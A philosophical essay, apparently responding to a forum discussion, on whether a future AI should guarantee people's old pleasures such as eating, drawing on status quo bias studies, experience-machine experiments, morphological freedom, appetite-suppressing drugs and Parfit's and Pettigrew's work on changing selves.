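To adapt the story to MrMind's list, suppose a pollutant makes everyone hungrier, itchier and more tired, and people take a permanent treatment that brings them back to normal. Then the pollutant clears, and everyone is about to become less hungry, less itchy and less tired than people are today. Probably no one would pay to have the lost itches back. Few would insist on needing eight hours of sleep again if six had become enough, and Bostrom and Ord mention a reduced need for sleep as a change their tests could assess. Appetite seems different, because many people would want to do something about it if they noticed that their dinners had become a little dull.

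If those guesses are right, the wish to keep itching looks like a bias, and the wish to stay as tired as people are now probably does too, but the wish to keep an appetite does not. The guesses only concern moderate reductions, though. A person who needs six hours of sleep still enjoys lying down at the end of the day, whereas MrMind was worried about losing that enjoyment completely.

### People who are told they are already in the machine

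De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed Nozick's experience machine thought experiment. In his story, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retold it, a stranger tells the reader that their whole life so far has been a computer program and asks whether they would like to be unplugged. If people refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality, they should be eager to leave the program.

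De Brigard gave each version of the story to 24 students. In one version their real life was in a maximum security prison, in another they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and in a third they were told nothing about their real life. About half of those given the Monaco version said they would stay in the machine. De Brigard concluded that status quo bias explains both these answers and why people turn down Nozick's original offer, and that the refusals are therefore not evidence that people value contact with reality. His later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), adds risk aversion as an explanation.

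Rowland objects that De Brigard reversed the bias instead of removing it, because in his stories the machine is the life people already have. We would also expect people who value both pleasure and reality to answer differently about the prison and Monaco. The groups are also so small that one student changing their answer would move the result by about four percentage points.

*Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) breaks down Weijers's own earlier results, which lets us estimate how much of the reluctance comes from attachment to one's present life. Acceptance was 40 percentage points higher for the version about a stranger who had spent half of life in the machine than for Nozick's wording. Removing distractions from the story accounted for 16 of those points, asking people to choose for a stranger instead of themselves accounted for 12, and making the stranger's past half real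 and half simulated accounted for the other 12. Choosing for a stranger also removes the chooser's attachment to their own life, so attachment might account for as many as 24 points in total, a large effect that still leaves much of the reluctance unexplained.

Weijers then studied what people were attached to. He asked 140 Americans whether they would move permanently into a machine where they would meet only simulated people, including improved versions of everyone they loved. He told a second group of 101 to also suppose that all their family and friends had already accepted places in machines of their own, and would be out of reach whether or not the participant accepted.

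| Version of the story | People asked | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| De Brigard: real life is in prison | 24 | 87% |
| De Brigard: real life is in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers: Nozick's original | 79 | 16% |
| Weijers: a stranger with half a life in the machine | 82 | 55% |
| Weijers: family and friends stay outside | 140 | 42% |
| Weijers: family and friends already in their own machines | 101 | 68% |

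The last two rows differ by 26 points. Real life was equally familiar in both versions apart from the missing people, yet without them two thirds were willing to leave it. This fits wedrifid's guess that people care far more about relationships than about digestion. It also makes "status quo bias" a poor name for much of the reluctance to leave, because few would call it an error to stay where one's children are.

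None of these experiments asked anyone to give up a kind of pleasure. Weijers's machine offered experiences that were more enjoyable and more varied than ordinary life, and its description did not exclude the pleasure of eating. MrMind feared a future without the experience of eating, and people's willingness to exchange real meals for simulated ones is weak evidence of how they would respond to losing that experience.

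### Cohen's reason for keeping things

Bostrom and Ord begin with an experiment that they admit may not show bias. Students were randomly given either a decorated mug or a large chocolate bar, then offered the chance to swap. About 90 percent kept what they had, although chance alone should have given half of them the gift they liked less. But if people grow fond of a gift as soon as they own it, keeping it is sensible. MrMind has had his appetite since birth, so he has had much longer than the students to grow fond of what he has.

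The political philosopher G. A. Cohen went further and argued that the existence of a valuable thing is itself a reason to keep it. In "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011), he objected to treating valuable things as if only the amount of value mattered, so that each should be replaced whenever something slightly more valuable is available. Someone who would let a fine old painting be destroyed to make room for a marginally better one does not really value the painting. Cohen distinguished this from personal value, which a thing has through its connection with someone's life. His example was an eraser he had kept since he became a lecturer. A new one would have worked just as well, but he would have hated to lose it.

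Cohen, a lifelong socialist, had no wish to preserve injustice. He thought that the existence of something valuable is a reason to keep it, but that a large enough improvement can outweigh that reason. His argument therefore helps MrMind against muflax, whose mechanical body felt only somewhat better than scratching. It helps much less against ata, who expected new pleasures to be orders of magnitude better than the old ones.

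It is also unclear whether Cohen's argument applies to pleasures. A painting is a particular object that persists, whereas a dinner is over in an hour, and people eat another the next day without feeling that they have lost anything irreplaceable. The pleasure of eating is a type of experience, and it continues only because new instances keep occurring. But languages and dances survive in the same way, and people mourn a language when its last speaker dies, even if everyone in the village speaks another one perfectly well. Cohen's reasoning can therefore plausibly be extended to types, at least those with a history and people who care about them.

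Cohen's argument may apply to MrMind without being extended. His own capacity to enjoy food is a particular thing he has had all his life, and it is bound up with his memories, much as the eraser was with Cohen's career. This version of the argument gives MrMind a reason to keep his appetite, but unlike the version about types, it gives nobody a reason to create an appetite in someone who has never had one. It also gives little reason to keep the itch, since Cohen wanted to conserve good things, and people at most tolerate an itch for the sake of the scratching.

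Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference, which makes it irrational by definition. But in "Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value" (2015), the philosopher Jacob Nebel argued that favoring the status quo as such is sometimes fully rational. Some theories judge a person's preferences only by how well they fit with that person's other attitudes. Nebel argued that these theories give no plausible grounds for calling someone irrational who simply cares about keeping what he has. Other theories require good reasons for a preference, and if Cohen is right, the value of existing things can be such a reason.

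This defense applies only to people who prefer the old thing knowing what the choice involves, not to those who have miscalculated. MrMind does not seem to have underestimated the grander pleasures, since he was willing to grant that they would be greater, but he may have overestimated how much he would miss the old ones. Bostrom and Ord cite evidence that people expect their emotional reactions to last longer than they do, so someone who expects to grieve over his dinners for centuries could grieve for only a small fraction of that time.

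### What happens to people who lose the pleasure of food

Some people have already lost much of the pleasure of eating. Most of the flavor of food is smell, so a person who loses the sense of smell to a virus or a head injury can still tell sweet from salty but not much more. If they still want the flavor back after years of bland food, status quo bias cannot explain the wish, because bland food has become the status quo. The wish might still come from loss aversion, if they keep comparing every meal with the ones they remember.

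People who live on tube feeding come closer to having a body that no longer needs meals. The film critic Roger Ebert lost the ability to eat, drink and speak after cancer surgery in 2006. In the hospital he became obsessed with the memory of a cold root beer. But in a 2010 essay, "Nil by Mouth", he wrote that living without food was less sad than his readers might imagine. What he missed was dining, with its jokes, gossip and arguments. Ebert is only one person, and he was unusually cheerful and had decades of meals to remember, but his account suggests that part of what people miss when they can no longer eat is company, which a utopia could provide without keeping hunger.

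Illness makes such cases hard to interpret. Ebert had been through cancer and could no longer speak or eat, so what he missed about dining was partly the conversation. He also didn't choose to give up eating and got nothing better in exchange, whereas ata expected MrMind to give up a pleasure because he had found something he liked more. A case like Ebert's can show what it is like to lose a pleasure without compensation, but not whether the loss would hurt if something better replaced it.

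### People who never had it

If the absence of a pleasure were harmful in itself, people born without a sense of smell should be about as badly off as those who lose it. A fair comparison has to exclude harms unrelated to the missing pleasure. People who cannot smell are in more danger from smoke and spoiled food, and they have reason to feel insecure in company because they cannot tell whether they need a wash. Both problems come from living among people who can smell, in houses where safety depends on it, and a well-designed future could remove them.

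People born without smell do not miss the scent of coffee because they have never known it, and the woman who had never been hungry would not miss hunger either. A hedonist can say that they have less pleasure than they might have had and are worse off without noticing. A desire theorist will reply that they lack nothing they want. Asking them how they feel cannot settle the disagreement, since both theories predict that they will report no loss.

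Taking a pleasure away therefore differs from never providing it. A person who has enjoyed food can long for it, as Ebert longed for a root beer, while a person who never had the pleasure has nothing to long for. The prospect of such longing gives MrMind a reason to resist losing the pleasure that does not depend on any bias, though Ebert's later calm suggests that the loss might be easier to bear than MrMind feared. If a future generation grew up without hunger or itching, MrMind's attachment to his own would not show that anyone had wronged them.

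## Does a guarantee of old pleasures conflict with the freedom to change oneself?

MrMind has some reason to keep his appetite, but he might later find a better reason to get rid of it, and he did not rule this out. If an AI had promised him hunger at every point in his future, the promise might then hinder him, depending on exactly what the AI had promised and what kind of change he wanted to make.

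### Why people want to change themselves

The plainest reason to change oneself is relief from suffering. Some people's hunger is far worse than the mild hunger MrMind wanted to keep. People with Prader-Willi syndrome, a genetic disorder, can feel hungry almost all the time however much they eat, and their families often have to lock up the food. A chronic itch can keep someone awake for years. To these people, a promise of hunger and itching forever would sound like a threat, and changing their bodies may be the only remedy.

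Others want new abilities. In *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body*, the enhancement researcher Anders Sandberg describes Todd Huffman, who implanted a magnet in one of his fingertips. Huffman expected to feel static magnetic fields but was more sensitive to the changing fields around motors and power cables. Sandberg calls a change like this an extension because it adds a new ability rather than strengthening an old one. He thinks people may discover what an extension is good for only by using it. This slightly supports ata's view, since MrMind cannot know in advance that he wouldn't enjoy the pleasures of a redesigned body. But Huffman gained his new sense without having to give up the taste of food.

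People also change themselves to have a say in who they are. Erik Sprague, a performer known as the Lizardman, has used tattoos, implants, sharpened teeth and a split tongue to look like a human lizard. He wanted to explore how changing his appearance would affect whether others saw him as a person. Few people would go that far, but many have fasted, trained or given up meat partly to become a certain sort of person. A cellist who resented every hour she spent eating might want to lose her appetite for a similar reason. She would not have to show anyone else that the change was an improvement, because she valued making the decision herself.

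### Morphological freedom

Sandberg (2013), in *Morphological Freedom*, defends a right to modify oneself, which he calls morphological freedom, and derives it from rights that most people already accept. He argues that if people have a right to live and to seek happiness, they need the freedom to act, because they disagree about what happiness is and how to reach it. That freedom is of little use to someone whose body another person controls, so people also need a right to their own bodies. Pursuing happiness may also require changing the body, whether by dyeing one's hair, taking antibiotics or changing sex. Since thinking depends on the brain, Sandberg extends the right to changes in the brain's structure.

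Sandberg's argument is weakest where he extends it to the brain. It begins with a person's own idea of happiness, but some changes to the brain would alter that idea, so they could make a person happy with a life he had good reason to avoid. Sandberg is aware of this difficulty. He limits his argument to informed, consenting adults and lists deliberate changes to the brain's motivational systems among the troublesome cases. He is right that hard cases do not refute a general principle, but hunger is a motivational system, so switching it off is one of the cases he sets aside.

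Morphological freedom includes the right not to change. Sandberg imagines a government official who could save money by curing disabled people. Many would welcome a cure, but others see their disability as part of who they are and would experience a compulsory cure as an attack on their dignity. An AI that regarded MrMind's hunger as a defect would be in the same position as the official, but with much more power.

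Sandberg has a practical reason for defending the right to change and the right to refuse together. A rule that only forbids coercion will lose support as the technology becomes familiar and people feel less threatened. A rule that also protects people who want to change has their support too. MrMind, who wanted to keep his bowels, and wedrifid, who wanted to be free of bowels, could therefore back the same rule.

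The rule does not give MrMind everything he asked for. Morphological freedom is a negative right, meaning that others must not interfere but do not have to help. If Sandberg wants green skin, nobody may stop him, but nobody has to pay for it. Likewise, nobody would have to feed MrMind, repair his failing taste buds or restore an appetite he had given up. Sandberg reports that some critics want a stronger right. Carrico, for example, argued in 2006 that real consent requires things such as trustworthy information, a guaranteed income and healthcare for all. Sandberg treats this mostly as a political disagreement about how to share resources. He favored the weaker right because he thought people should not have to support changes they consider useless or wrong. That reason is much less convincing if an AI does the work and nobody has to go without.

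Morphological freedom also protects MrMind only from what other people do to him. If he freely gives up his appetite and later regrets it, nobody has violated his right. A guarantee could protect him from his own mistake, but only by limiting what he may do to himself or by obliging someone to help him undo the change.

### Three guarantees and three freedoms

A guarantee about eating can cover the opportunity to eat, the capacity to enjoy it, or the desire for it. The freedom to change oneself includes the freedom to make changes one can undo, to make changes nobody can undo, and to bind oneself, which means arranging now to be unable to do something later. The table shows where these guarantees and freedoms conflict, assuming that nobody can waive the guarantee, not even the person it protects.

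| What the AI guarantees | Changing oneself reversibly | Changing oneself irreversibly | Binding oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opportunity to eat | No conflict | No conflict | Conflict for someone who wants to be kept away from food |
| The capacity to enjoy eating | No conflict, if the capacity may lie dormant | Conflict for someone who wants to lose the capacity for good | Conflict for someone who wants to make sure it never returns |
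| The desire to eat | Conflict, even over a short break | Conflict | Conflict for someone who wants to make sure it never returns |

If the guarantee covers only the opportunity to eat, the AI just has to keep food within reach. People can then change their own bodies however they like, and someone who has lost all sense of taste can ignore the food. The exception is a person who wants the food out of reach. Some gamblers ask casinos to turn them away, and someone trying to eat less might ask an AI to empty the kitchen and ignore any later pleading. *31 Laws of Fun* supports such requests to some extent, since Yudkowsky warns there that extra options do not always help people, especially if they face a dangerous temptation all their lives and must never give in even once. In a future where food does no harm, few people would need this protection, so the conflict would be small.

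A sleeping woman sees nothing but still has the capacity to see. Similarly, someone who has switched off her hunger keeps the capacity for it as long as she can switch it back on. A guarantee of capacity in this sense does not conflict with any reversible change. A stricter guarantee, which required the capacity to keep working at all times, would prevent people from switching off hunger even for an afternoon, and it is hard to see who would benefit.

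Either version of the guarantee conflicts with removing a pleasure irreversibly, and for some people that restriction would matter. Sandberg argues that permanent changes to the body matter to people partly because they are permanent, and would lose most of their meaning if people could reverse them. A hermit who renounces food but could quickly restore his appetite may feel that he has only skipped some meals. Yet marriage vows mean a great deal to people who know they can divorce. The hermit could still renounce food and keep to his decision every day, losing only the certainty that he could never reverse it.

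Sandberg's account gives little support for forbidding the hermit's choice. He argues that if the right to change oneself rests on autonomy, it cannot include changes that undermine autonomy. That would rule out destroying one's ability to deliberate, but a person without an appetite can deliberate as well as anyone. If the right rests on people's interests, it excludes changes that defeat those interests, and he gives the example of permanently lowering one's intelligence. Losing the enjoyment of food might also be against a person's interests, unless something better replaced it, as ata expected. So the case for a ban has to rest mainly on the risk that people will make mistakes they cannot correct.

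A person can have a capacity without using it, but someone who feels no inclination to eat, and would feel none if a good dinner appeared, does not want to eat. To guarantee a desire, an AI would therefore have to keep it active. This is much harder than forbidding an operation, because people can lose desires without one, by falling ill, making new friends or finding something they like more. To keep MrMind wanting metal music for ten thousand years, an AI would have to control what he heard and learned, or adjust his brain whenever his interest faded. Adjusting his brain without his request would violate his right not to be changed. Guaranteeing a desire can therefore violate both the right to change and the right to refuse change. It also resembles denisbider's plan to edit people's preferences.

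The wish behind such a guarantee is still understandable. Wedrifid told MrMind, "I want my future self to share my values," and most parents would want to go on loving their children. People may protect such things without being forced to. Sandberg cites a 2008 survey by Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, in which 35 to 54 percent of students were willing to enhance traits such as reflexes, rote memory and wakefulness. Only 13 percent were willing to enhance their empathy and 9 percent their kindness, which they regarded as closer to who they were. The survey was about strengthening traits, so it is only indirect evidence about removing them. It also gives less reason to expect people to protect simple pleasures than kindness, since many students would change their wakefulness, and a person who was always wide awake would lose the pleasure of resting when tired.

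Yudkowsky doubted that the desire for simple pleasures would last. "We can't keep these exact human emotions forever," he wrote in *Changing Emotions* (2009), and he assumed that nobody would still want chocolate-chip cookies when the last sun grows cold. MrMind might still want them, as his request implies. But he asked only that the pleasures remain available, not that anyone make sure he keeps wanting them. He needs the opportunity and capacity to enjoy them, and a rule that nobody else may alter his desires without his consent. That rule already follows from the right not to be changed.

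People might want to bind their later selves. MrMind might want to make sure that he never loses his appetite, whatever he says later, while the hermit might want to make sure that his never returns. A capacity guarantee that nobody can waive would give MrMind what he wants, but it would impose the same thing on the hermit. If each could instead make his own choice permanent, both would later be less free to change, even though the AI had guaranteed nothing. Whether an earlier self may bind a later one in this way is a separate question.

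### Drugs that already reduce appetite

People can already weaken the desire to eat, one of the desires on MrMind's list, with a weekly injection. Doctors prescribe semaglutide and tirzepatide for diabetes and obesity, and both drugs imitate gut hormones that help people feel full. Patients can still eat whenever they want, and they can stop the injections.

Martin, Carmichael and colleagues (2025), in *Tirzepatide on ingestive behavior in adults with overweight or obesity*, randomly assigned 114 people to six weeks of tirzepatide, a placebo or an older drug. Several of the researchers worked for Eli Lilly, which makes tirzepatide. At a lunch where they could eat as much as they liked, people in the tirzepatide group ate about 930 calories at the start of the study and about 530 fewer after three weeks, while the placebo group ate about as much as before. The tirzepatide group also felt less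 hungry than the placebo group and had weaker cravings for sweets, starches and fatty food, though not for fruit and vegetables. They did not report clearly more effort to restrain themselves, so they seem to have eaten less because they wanted less.

Hunger and craving are forms of wanting, which can fall without an equal fall in enjoyment. In *Changes in Eating Behavior and Food Preferences After Semaglutide or Tirzepatide Initiation*, Camajani, Frigerio and colleagues (2026) followed 38 adults with obesity through their first three months on semaglutide or tirzepatide, and asked about enjoyment as well.

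| Average self-rating, from 0 to 10 | Before treatment | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Craving for sweet food | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| Craving for savory food | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| Difficulty resisting hunger between meals | 5.9 | 3.1 |
| Feeling of fullness from meals | 6.0 | 7.5 |

Camajani and colleagues also report a "moderate reduction in food-related pleasure", which patients rated at 3.7 out of 10 on average. This figure is the most relevant to MrMind but the least reliable in the study. The researchers asked about pleasure only after three months, so patients had to remember how much they used to enjoy their food. The study also had no comparison group and used an unvalidated questionnaire. More than half the patients reported moderate or severe nausea or changes in taste, and nausea alone can make eating less enjoyable. The evidence that these drugs reduce the desire for food is therefore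 stronger than the evidence that they reduce the pleasure of eating it.

The reduction may not last even while people stay on the drugs. Camajani and colleagues cite one trial in which semaglutide kept cravings for savory food down for two years. In another, the drug suppressed appetite more than a placebo at 20 weeks, but the difference was no longer statistically significant at 40 or 60 weeks.

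The best-known evidence about stopping concerns weight. In 2022, John Wilding and colleagues reported that within a year of stopping semaglutide after 68 weeks, people had regained about two thirds of the weight they had lost. They had also stopped receiving support with diet and exercise, so stopping the drug may not explain all of the regain. The regain suggests that appetite came back, but a person can regain weight without enjoying food as much as before. Martin's and Camajani's measurements don't show whether that enjoyment returns, because they come from people who were still being treated.

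A guarantee that people would always want food as much as they do now would forbid these drugs, although many patients take them because they want to crave food less. A guarantee of opportunity would allow them, and so would a guarantee of capacity that let the capacity lie dormant. However, the drugs are only a limited model of the changes ata had in mind. They weaken a troublesome appetite and leave the rest of the person much as before. Patients can also regain the appetite by stopping the injections, while someone who had the relevant parts of the brain rebuilt could not reverse the change that way.

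### A century of hunger

Suppose Ines, the cellist, keeps her hunger for a hundred years, then has it switched off to give herself more time for music. Fifty years later, she wants it back. Whether she can get it depends on what the AI promised her.

If a person who gave up her hunger could waive the guarantee, she lost her claim to it when she agreed to the change. She was free to alter herself, and nobody has wronged her. But nobody has to restore her hunger, and perhaps nobody can, if the designers removed the parts of her brain that produced it and kept no record of them. A kind AI could build her a new appetite, but dinner might be delicious without tasting as it did in her first century. She might be disappointed if she wanted her hunger back for the sake of those memories.

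An AI could instead agree to switch off Ines's hunger only if it kept a way to restore it and promised to do so on request. It could keep a complete record of her from before the change, but restoring her whole brain from that record would erase fifty years of her life, including all the music she had given up dinner for. When Yudkowsky described people who changed themselves badly being "murdered" and replaced by an earlier backup, a commenter replied that someone restored from a recent backup loses only a wasted day. That seems a reasonable way to view the loss of a day, but hardly the loss of fifty years. The AI would have to restore the hunger alone, by fitting old circuits into a brain that had gone on changing without them.

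*Changing Emotions* describes a similar problem. Yudkowsky imagined a man who becomes a woman for a while, in brain as well as body, and asked how she could make sense of memories recorded by circuits that no longer existed in their old form. His tentative solution was a brain that kept both sets of circuits and could run either. A commenter who had changed sex objected that he assumed too readily that gendered behavior is built into the brain at birth. The point about memory could hold even if the commenter was right. For Ines, it suggests leaving the hunger circuits in place but silent, so that they can adapt along with the rest of her brain and perhaps help her remember what being hungry was like. This would take no time away from the cello, though she might dislike keeping circuits she wanted to be rid of.

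If nobody can waive the guarantee, the result depends on whether hunger has to keep working or only has to remain restorable. If it has to keep working, Ines never gets her fifty years without it, and she may come to hate dinner. If it only has to remain restorable, she can live without hunger for fifty years and then get it back. The only thing she can't do is order the AI to destroy the means of restoring it. She might have given that order twenty years in, at the height of her enthusiasm, and she would have regretted it thirty years later.

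Ines might also never ask for her hunger back. Yudkowsky wrote about emotions, "Make the wrong shift, and you won't want to change back." If the same is true of hunger, then her not asking for fifty years was poor evidence that switching it off had been a good idea. The AI could bring her hunger back for a month every ten years, so that she could compare living with and without it while she remembered both. She would probably cancel the month in advance if she could, for the same reason that she never asked. If she agreed beforehand to give up the option of cancelling, that would slightly limit her freedom to change herself.

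### What would make self-modification safe?

The word "safe" in ata's reply to MrMind might mean that someone understands the change, that the person consents to it, that somebody has tested it, or that the person can undo it.

The effects of changing a brain are hard to understand because its parts depend on each other. In an essay published the day before *Changing Emotions*, Yudkowsky argued that evolution had adapted each part to work with the others as they are. His example was people with Williams syndrome, who lack a stretch of chromosome 7. They are extremely sociable and often talk fluently, but struggle with shapes and simple arithmetic. Following the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, Yudkowsky suggested that the front of their brains has too much influence because the back is smaller than usual, even though the front has not grown. One commenter instead attributed the fluency to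 people practicing the skills they still have. If Yudkowsky was right, shrinking one part of a brain can strengthen the effects of another, so someone who removes hunger cannot assume that everything else will stay the same.

The tirzepatide trial offers a faint hint of this. Martin and colleagues found that people on the drug scored slightly lower, by about a tenth of a point, than the placebo group on a questionnaire about impulsiveness. They compared many secondary results without correcting for the number of comparisons, so the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, a drug that people took to lose weight also slightly changed how they behaved in general.

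Some commenters thought Yudkowsky exaggerated the danger, because brains adapt well and people can recover from severe damage. One proposed making a small change and then waiting a few years before the next. That seems sensible for a single change such as removing hunger, but a person might make hundreds of changes over thousands of years, and Yudkowsky had already suggested that early changes might use up the tolerance needed for later ones.

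Testing can reveal harms that nobody predicted, but some may take a long time to appear. Yudkowsky warned that certain kinds of madness might develop slowly, and that people might not notice their goals shifting a little at a time. Ines could learn very little from a three-month trial about her fiftieth year without hunger. Sandberg points out that someone also has to go first, because people can learn about new modifications only by trying them. He suggests that those who go first may owe others a record of what happened.

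Sandberg does not think risk must stay below a fixed level to count as safe, because people value the benefits so differently. He cares more about whether someone handles the risk responsibly, as Huffman did by working out how to make his implant less dangerous. He also proposes asking whether people would still experiment on themselves if they could have medical supervision and complete pain relief. Someone who wanted the pain or the attention would lose interest. The question is useful for detecting self-harm, but it would not detect an error like Ines's, because she would have welcomed all the supervision available.

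Consent has to come before the change. Approval afterward counts for little if the change produced it, since everyone in denisbider's permanent bliss would presumably approve of it. The person consenting should also know what they are giving up. After a hundred years of dinners, Ines knows this far better than a twenty-year-old would, but she can learn what it is like to live without hunger only by trying it. Her consent is therefore much better informed if she can try it and go back.

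Reversibility therefore provides much of the protection when understanding, testing and consent fall short. But if "safe" includes "reversible", ata's right to safe self-modification already guarantees capacity, because no safe change could permanently destroy MrMind's ability to enjoy food. MrMind would have most of what he wanted, but ata's rule would not cover the hermit's permanent renunciation. If "safe" does not include "reversible", the hermit is free to renounce pleasure permanently, but MrMind could lose his appetite forever through a well-informed mistake, so ata was too quick to say that MrMind had little to worry about.

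*31 Laws of Fun* suggests a compromise in which more dangerous options are harder to unlock. An AI could let the hermit permanently destroy his appetite after he had lived without it for twenty years, had it back for one, and asked several times for its removal. A determined person could meet these conditions, and hardly anyone would do so on impulse. But they would not protect someone whose mistaken enthusiasm outlasted the waiting period.

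Many people would not need to modify themselves. Yudkowsky also advised changing people's surroundings before their minds, and preferring small mental changes to large ones. Someone annoyed by hunger could eat dinner earlier, and someone bored with dinner could find a better cook. An itch might need only softer clothes. If these measures turned out badly, people could reverse them the next day without any change to the brain. They would not be enough for people with Prader-Willi syndrome, whose hunger persists however much they eat. For them, the smallest sufficient change might be to reduce hunger to an ordinary level, which could let them enjoy a meal and then stop wanting food.

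## If a person's wishes change, which wishes should count?

If Ines had told the AI to destroy every means of restoring her hunger, both that order and her later wish to have the hunger back would have been hers, so telling an AI to do what she wants does not settle which wish it should follow. Ata's forecast that MrMind would soon stop wanting at least some of his old pleasures raises the same question. MrMind had asked ata to "not encode your skepticism into an AI".

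Ata's forecast may well be right, but it would be a poor reason for a designer to leave food out. Ata wrote "probably" and "all of these", so MrMind might keep half the items on his list forever without proving ata wrong. In a future without death, "very long" could also mean five thousand years, and he would still want to eat during that time.

The two possible mistakes also differ greatly in how much harm they do. If the designer keeps food available and MrMind loses interest, the AI maintains a kitchen that nobody uses, whereas removing food when he would have stayed interested takes away something he loves. Even a designer who is 95 percent sure that MrMind will lose interest should remove the option only if the burden of keeping it is greater than a twentieth of what he stands to lose.

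Suppose, though, that ata is right, and that MrMind at age four thousand wants nothing to do with food. The AI could follow whatever he wants at the time, hold him to what he asked for as a young man, or give some weight to both.

### Letting the present self decide

Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) describes Blandine, who wanted for years to play in a band but has lost that wish completely and now wants to study particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a new band and a university offers her a place. Most people would probably tell her to study physics. If MrMind's love of food has gone as completely as Blandine's wish to play in a band, it is hard to see why he should go on eating for the sake of the man who wrote the request.

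Always obeying the present self works well for choices a person can take back, since Blandine can return to music at fifty if she changes her mind again. It works badly for permanent changes because it gives the most power to whichever self acts first. If someone has his appetite destroyed this afternoon, none of his later selves can choose to enjoy food again.

### Binding a later self

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compares this with asking a friend never to give you cigarettes, however much you plead. The friend can keep refusing because addiction clouds judgement.

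Parfit thought most people believe that a person whose judgement is unclouded can always release others from promises they made to him, whatever the promises say. He compared this to a general who orders an attack at dawn and tells his troops to disregard any later order. If the general then orders a retreat, they should retreat. By the same reasoning, an AI that had promised never to remove MrMind's appetite could refuse to do so if he asked during a fever or a week of despair. It would have much less reason to refuse if he asked calmly after thinking about it for a century.

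Parfit then described a case in which a promise might still bind even after the person who asked for it has calmly changed his mind. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. As a socialist, he intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless he revokes it with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. "I regard my ideals as essential to me," he tells her. If he loses them, he wants her to think that he no longer exists and that her husband is his "corrupted later self". In middle age he does ask. Parfit thought she might plausibly believe that he cannot release her, because she made her promise to the young man she married.

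Parfit used "later self" in an unusually strong sense, in which an earlier self can be as good as dead while the person lives on. He thought that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories, intentions and character, which comes in degrees. A ninety-year-old Nobel Peace Prize winner who confesses that he injured a policeman while drunk at twenty may deserve no punishment, because so little connects him to his younger self. Parfit found it plausible that a person's commitments are also weaker when these connections are weak.

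Losing an appetite alone probably would not make MrMind a new self in this sense, since Ebert remained recognizably himself after he could no longer eat, but four thousand years of redesign might. MrMind said his concern was partly about identity, so he could make the Russian's speech about dinner with some sincerity, though it would sound odd coming from most people.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, found a flaw in the example. Parfit also suggested that a person can bind only himself, but if the middle-aged landowner really is someone else, the young socialist has given away another man's inheritance. Together with Parfit's point about release, this means that a person can rarely bind his later self. MrMind at four thousand can waive the promise if he is the same person, and if he is a different person, the earlier MrMind has no right to decide what that person's body must crave.

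Beck added that the wife will also have changed in twenty years, so by Parfit's reasoning her promise may no longer bind her either. An AI built to keep its commitments unchanged would avoid this second problem, but the husband would still have changed.

MrMind can't avoid influencing his later selves, because they will inherit the result whether he keeps his appetite or removes it. The objection is consistent with this, since he can give them an appetite without forbidding them to get rid of it. Binding later selves seems easiest to defend when it guards against clouded judgement, as it did for Odysseus, who needed the ropes only until his ship was out of earshot of the Sirens.

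### Weighing the wishes of different times

Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers someone who knows that if they marry they will prefer being unmarried, and that if they stay unmarried they will prefer being married. Following the later self's wishes doesn't settle the choice, because each option produces a later self who prefers the other. Bykvist answers that people's feelings about a life count only if they have them while leading it. So, on this view, the person should compare how they would feel about marriage if married with how they would feel about single life if single.

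This principle supports ata's position. MrMind dislikes the idea of a life without food, but he is judging that life from outside it. If he would feel better about that life while living it than he would about a life with dinners while living that one, the change would be prudent. However, people in denisbider's permanent bliss would also feel wonderful about their lives. Bykvist was asking what is good for the person choosing, so any objection to how someone came to lead a life needs a different basis.

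Pettigrew gives present wishes some weight as well. He spent years trying to decide whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he valued. In *Choosing for changing selves I*, he explains that he came to treat himself as a kind of corporate body, made up of selves with different values. To choose between options, he takes a weighted average of how much each self values them:

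value of an option = (w₁ × u₁) + (w₂ × u₂) + … + (wₙ × uₙ)

Here each u is how much one past, present or future self values the outcome, each w is the weight that self receives, and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose MrMind is deciding whether to give up his appetite and considers only two times, now and a thousand years from now. The scores out of 10 are invented. In the first row, his later self has kept his appetite, and in the second, he has lived without it.

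| | Present self's score | Later self's score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the appetite | 8 | 7 |
| Drop the appetite | 2 | 9 |

With equal weights, keeping it is worth (0.5 × 8) + (0.5 × 7) = 7.5, and dropping it is worth (0.5 × 2) + (0.5 × 9) = 5.5, so he should keep it. If the present self gets a tenth of the weight, keeping it is worth 7.1 and dropping it is worth 8.3, so he should drop it. The two options tie when the present self gets a quarter of the weight.

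The score of 9 holds only if ata's forecast is certain to come true. Pettigrew's method uses the present self's beliefs about how likely each outcome is. If MrMind thinks there is a 60 percent chance that he will rate his new life at 9 and a 40 percent chance that he will rate it at 3, the expected score falls to 6.6. With this much doubt about the forecast, both selves give keeping the appetite the higher score, so he should keep it whatever the weights are.

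The method also requires every self to use the same scale. Pettigrew compares ignoring this requirement to working out the Earth's average temperature from Celsius readings in the north and Fahrenheit readings in the south. A redesigned MrMind with far stronger feelings might rate something "9" that the present MrMind has no number for.

How the options are described can also change the advice. In one of Pettigrew's examples, adopting a girl called Sophie is worth 2 and not adopting her is worth 1. When he splits the first outcome according to whether she turns out to be an introvert or an extrovert, the value of adopting falls to 0 and the advice reverses. He proposes describing the outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about. For MrMind, that might include whether his friends still eat, as well as things he has not yet learned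 to care about.

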